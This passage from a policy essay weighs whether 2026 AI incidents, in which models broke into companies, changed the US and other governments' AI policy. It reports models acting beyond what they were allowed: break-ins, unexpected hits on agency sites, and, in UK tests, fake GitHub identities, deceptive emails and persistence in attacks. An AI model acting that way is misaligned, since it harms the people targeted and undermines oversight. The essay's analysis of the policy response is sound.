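An incident can change officials' beliefs only after they hear about it. Google's model broke into three companies in May, before Trump signed the June order, but Google confirmed this only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked. Unless Google had told the government privately, those break-ins cannot explain the order. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal what happened in June, so Australian policy in July and August is not evidence of how the government reacted to it.

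### Measures that were already under way

The summer's incidents can't have prompted several of the measures, which were decided earlier. Illinois's governor signed the audit law two days before the attack on Hugging Face began. In 2024, the EU's AI Act set the date on which the Commission's enforcement powers would begin. Later requests for information could be a response to the incidents, but a regulator that has just gained the power to ask questions would probably ask some anyway. Questions about how developers contain unreleased models would be better evidence of learning than questions about, say, copyright.

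The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigation of AI laboratories shows why the date a measure began matters more than the date it was announced. An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, although the timing of the confirmation made it look like a reaction to the incidents.

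California is harder to classify. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that a new California law creates a process for validating AI auditors. The state's legislators normally introduce bills by February and finish them by the end of August, so they probably had the idea before July. But they can still amend bills late in the session, and comparing the text before and after 21 July could show whether the incidents led to any additions.

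The June order told officials to design the White House framework within 60 days, so it was due around 1 August regardless of any incident. Because they presented it to companies on 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, it is the easiest measure to mistake for a response to that attack.

The administration did not publish the framework. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes it from sources and press reports. Developers may give the government a model for up to 30 days before release, in a form as close to launch-ready as possible. The framework therefore does little about unreleased models that a lab uses internally, although one such model was involved in the Hugging Face attack. It also appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download, including the Chinese ones that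 worry Washington most.

One reported provision would limit employees' access to their own company's model during the review. It might reflect what officials had just heard about unreleased models, but it might just as easily be meant to prevent theft of a valuable model, since the June order had already mentioned protection against insiders. Nothing else in the reports suggests that the incidents changed the design.

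### What lay behind the June order

The June order could still reflect learning from an earlier event. Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026) traces it to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model but did not release it to the public. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease et al., 2026) also connects the order with reports that frontier models could find and exploit software flaws on a large scale. The administration had mocked "hand-wringing about safety" but now had a procedure for examining models before release. Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls this the administration's first direct engagement with such testing.

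Officials seem to have learned what a model could do for a hacker. The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out a policy of hardening computer systems against "external threats", protecting American technology from theft and developing the country's AI capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency, the electronic intelligence agency, decides which models the scheme covers, based on their ability in cyber operations. The section on crime directs prosecutors to pursue people who use AI to break into computers, but no person did so in the Hugging Face incident.

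Trump kept the same goal when he signed the June order. On 21 May he had cancelled a signing ceremony for an earlier draft, telling reporters that he did not want to endanger the American lead over China (Magnolia Tribune, *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models*, 2026). Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, had lobbied against the draft overnight. Sacks reportedly called it "just something doomers wanted". The June order allowed the government 30 days with a model, down from up to 90 in the May draft.

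Both versions ruled out compulsory licensing, so lobbying does not explain why the scheme is voluntary. Lobbying is a good explanation for the shorter window, because the two drafts came less than two weeks apart and are otherwise nearly identical, and nobody has reported new evidence from that period that 30 days were enough.

### The Accord, layer by layer

The White House Accord of 29 September came after most of the disclosures, so it could be a response to them. Trump signed the one-page document with executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's xAI. The companies promised four layers of control. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December they agreed on dates with the administration.

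| Layer | Who does the checking | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on models during training and use | The company's engineers | Announce a process by 31 December, and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| A team that checks whether the controls work | Other employees of the company | Form the team by 31 December |
| Outside assessment | An auditor or evaluator whom the company hires | Hire one by 31 December |
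| Board oversight | A committee of the company's independent directors | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

None of the four layers includes a government body. The White House can ask how the work is going, as it did in December. Trump called the promises "morally binding", but National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that the Accord has no penalties or supervising agency. Business Standard adds that the Accord sets no common auditor or testing method. The companies are to meet regularly to agree on standards among themselves.

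Under the December dates, companies may hire their auditors a month before they have standards to audit against. National Law Review compares the arrangement to the outside audits that banks and public companies undergo. Those companies also choose and pay their auditors, but an outside body writes the accounting rules, and in the United States a public board inspects the audit firms. An AI company that writes its own minimum standards could pass an honest audit even if its controls were too weak.

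The promises might gain some legal force indirectly. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) suggests that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. A court might then hold a company to that standard after an accident. The FTC can also treat a broken public promise as deception, although its chairman is a vice-chair of Trump's task force on AI.

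The signatories could also face antitrust suits if they cooperate too closely. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already filed such suits over companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. If the administration wanted the laboratories to slow down together, it could ask Congress to shield them from these suits, and such a request would be good evidence that its priorities had changed.

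### The case for the Accord, and against it

In The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), Zuckerberg defends the Accord as "a start" that the whole industry could accept. This defence has some force, since the signatories compete fiercely and disagree about how dangerous their models are. Defenders can also point out that developers know things about their systems that regulators do not, and that detailed technical rules might soon be out of date. The companies did not reject regulation either. The Accord, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), accepts that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

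Critics answer that the people with the most to gain from a launch still control the process. Nat Purser, whose institute supports compulsory audits, argues in WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that it is becoming harder to understand why they do what they do, which may make this problem worse. Her argument weakens the comparison with finance, where an accountant who finds an odd payment can usually ask someone to explain it.

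The Cato Institute, which favours limited government, warns of the opposite danger in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. It argues that officials who can shut down any model might use the power against companies they dislike, and says the White House has already applied its evaluation framework arbitrarily. It calls for a clear threshold for government action, and cites a draft bill from Anthropic that defines a catastrophic risk by the possibility of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. None of the 2026 incidents is known to have done nearly that much harm, so they would matter under such a law only if officials could act on them as evidence of the harm later incidents might do.

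### What the Accord says about beliefs

The best sign of learning in the Accord is the companies' promise to stop their own models from hacking into technical systems or gaining access to them "in unintended ways". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects this promise with break-ins that four of the six signatories had already disclosed. The June order dealt with outsiders who attack American systems or steal American models, while the new promise covers unintended behavior by American models, during training as well as public use.

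Khong looked for this kind of detail in the decisions on Vietnam, because a politician who only wanted to reassure voters could have signed a page about responsible innovation. The White House repeated the point in its account of the December meeting. But nobody has published the Accord's drafts. If the companies supplied the sentence, it mainly shows what they had learned, and Trump may have signed it because it required nothing of his government.

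Suppose a government that had learned from the summer's incidents would sign such an accord with probability 0.7. One that had not learned might sign with probability 0.5, since an election was five weeks away and the companies were willing. The likelihood ratio is then 1.4, so an observer who saw a 20 per cent chance that the government had learned should raise it to about 26 per cent. These figures are illustrative, but a much higher ratio would be hard to justify for a one-page accord that the government can ignore without penalty.

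### Voters, companies and parties

Public opinion was hostile to AI before the election. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. The poll question combined AI with data centres, and people who object to a data centre may be thinking of electricity bills, water or noise. A politician responding to those voters would have reason to express general worry about AI, but less reason to write specifically about models hacking things.

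The White House set deadlines for the Accord a month after the 3 November election, when it could have let the agreement drop. That is mild evidence of a concern that went beyond the election, but the political pressure had not gone away. Democrats will control both houses from January and have promised hearings. The deadlines fall on either side of the new Congress's opening, and the last is a day or so before the president's task force is due to report. An administration that wanted to show that self-policing worked would choose similar dates.

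Lobbying explains what the Accord leaves out better than what it contains. Musk and Zuckerberg opposed the May draft, which included a 90-day government review, but in September they signed the Accord, which has no government review. Zuckerberg may have changed his mind about the danger after Meta's own model broke into another company, but he could have signed without doing so, because the Accord gave him most of what he had wanted in May.

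Partisan conflict makes it hard to tell what Congress learned from the incidents. In mid-September, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their AI bill. But Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus while Trump opposed regulation, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, saw almost no chance of action before the midterms. The lack of a law does not show that members learned nothing. Hawley's willingness to oppose a president of his own party suggests conviction, but he and Blumenthal had been proposing AI rules together since 2023, so the incidents can at most have strengthened a belief he already held.

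New supporters of AI safety are better evidence of learning than long-standing ones. Lau and colleagues report that House members from both parties started an AI safety caucus in November, with more than two dozen members. The members plan to use it to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction or are compromised, which closely fits the year's events. The founders also say they want to curb the dangers without giving up American leadership.

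The FRONTIER Act allows a cleaner comparison because there are versions from before and after the incidents. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in June with rules on incident reports and independent audits. In November Representative Lori Trahan, his Democratic co-author, was rewriting it to require more incident reporting and new checks on AI systems that help to build other AI systems. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. If the summer's events had persuaded both of them, they should have moved in the same direction. Trahan's rewriting also followed an election that strengthened her position, which explains the timing at least as well as the incidents do.

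Dated drafts could help separate these explanations by showing whether the Accord's sentence about hacking existed before 21 July. Comparing agencies could also help, since, as Levy suggested, they could differ according to their experience. OpenAI's agents had interacted unexpectedly with Securities and Exchange Commission websites and with Census Bureau data. Transluce, a research laboratory, also reported an unsuccessful attempt on an Education Department site by agents that seemed to come from OpenAI. If experience matters most, those three agencies should tighten their rules on AI before departments that learned of the incidents only from the news.

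### Institutions with first-hand experience

Britain's AI Security Institute showed the clearest learning by a public body. During its own tests in July, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. According to Nolan, these included creating fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some safeguards. Its staff said they did not fully understand why the models had acted against real targets, and began building new network controls and live monitoring.

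In this case the experience, the admitted surprise and the new routine came close together, and neither an election nor lobbying explains them. The admission was embarrassing for an institute whose job is to test other people's models safely. A later disclosure made the episode more worrying. The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5 was very hard to turn away from its attack, even after the company told the model that it was dealing with real developers. Still, the people who learned were testers who already thought such behaviour possible. Their new controls make testing safer but do not change Britain's plans for AI.

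Australia also had first-hand experience, though as a victim. Albanese publicly complained about late disclosure, which concerns how companies treat governments. A parliamentary inquiry is meant to find things out, so it is weak evidence of what ministers already believe. Like the EU, Australia could limit frontier models without restricting many developers of its own, so its politicians' warnings are also weaker evidence.

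### Goals and procedures

Every measure governments adopted changed procedures. Illinois and California dealt with audits, the EU began using powers it already had, and the US government asked companies for access to models and promises about controls. Some of these procedures may save lives. But Trump continued to reject calls for a slowdown, and Business Standard quotes him as saying, "Whoever wins AI wins." The Accord fits that goal well because the companies can meet all its deadlines without delaying a model.

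The American response could still involve learning as well as tactics. If officials now accept that American companies' models can break into other systems without being told to, they have changed a belief about cause and effect. That would count as learning by Haas's test, even if staying ahead of China remained their first priority. By Nye's test it would be simple learning. The only evidence that officials accept this is one sentence in the Accord, repeated in December.

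Some legislators have proposed changing the goal, but they are not in power. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists. The FRONTIER Act is less drastic and more likely to attract Republicans. It would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if there were an imminent catastrophic risk, so officials would sometimes have to choose between a domestic company's progress and safety.

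Democrats cannot enact either bill alone. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* notes that most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will have 56, and that Trump can veto what passes. House Democratic committee leaders have asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours, but the companies can decline. If a version of the FRONTIER Act reaches Trump with the emergency power intact, whether he signs it will be better evidence of his priorities than his signature on the Accord, because a later commerce secretary could use that power against the companies Trump wants to win the AI race.
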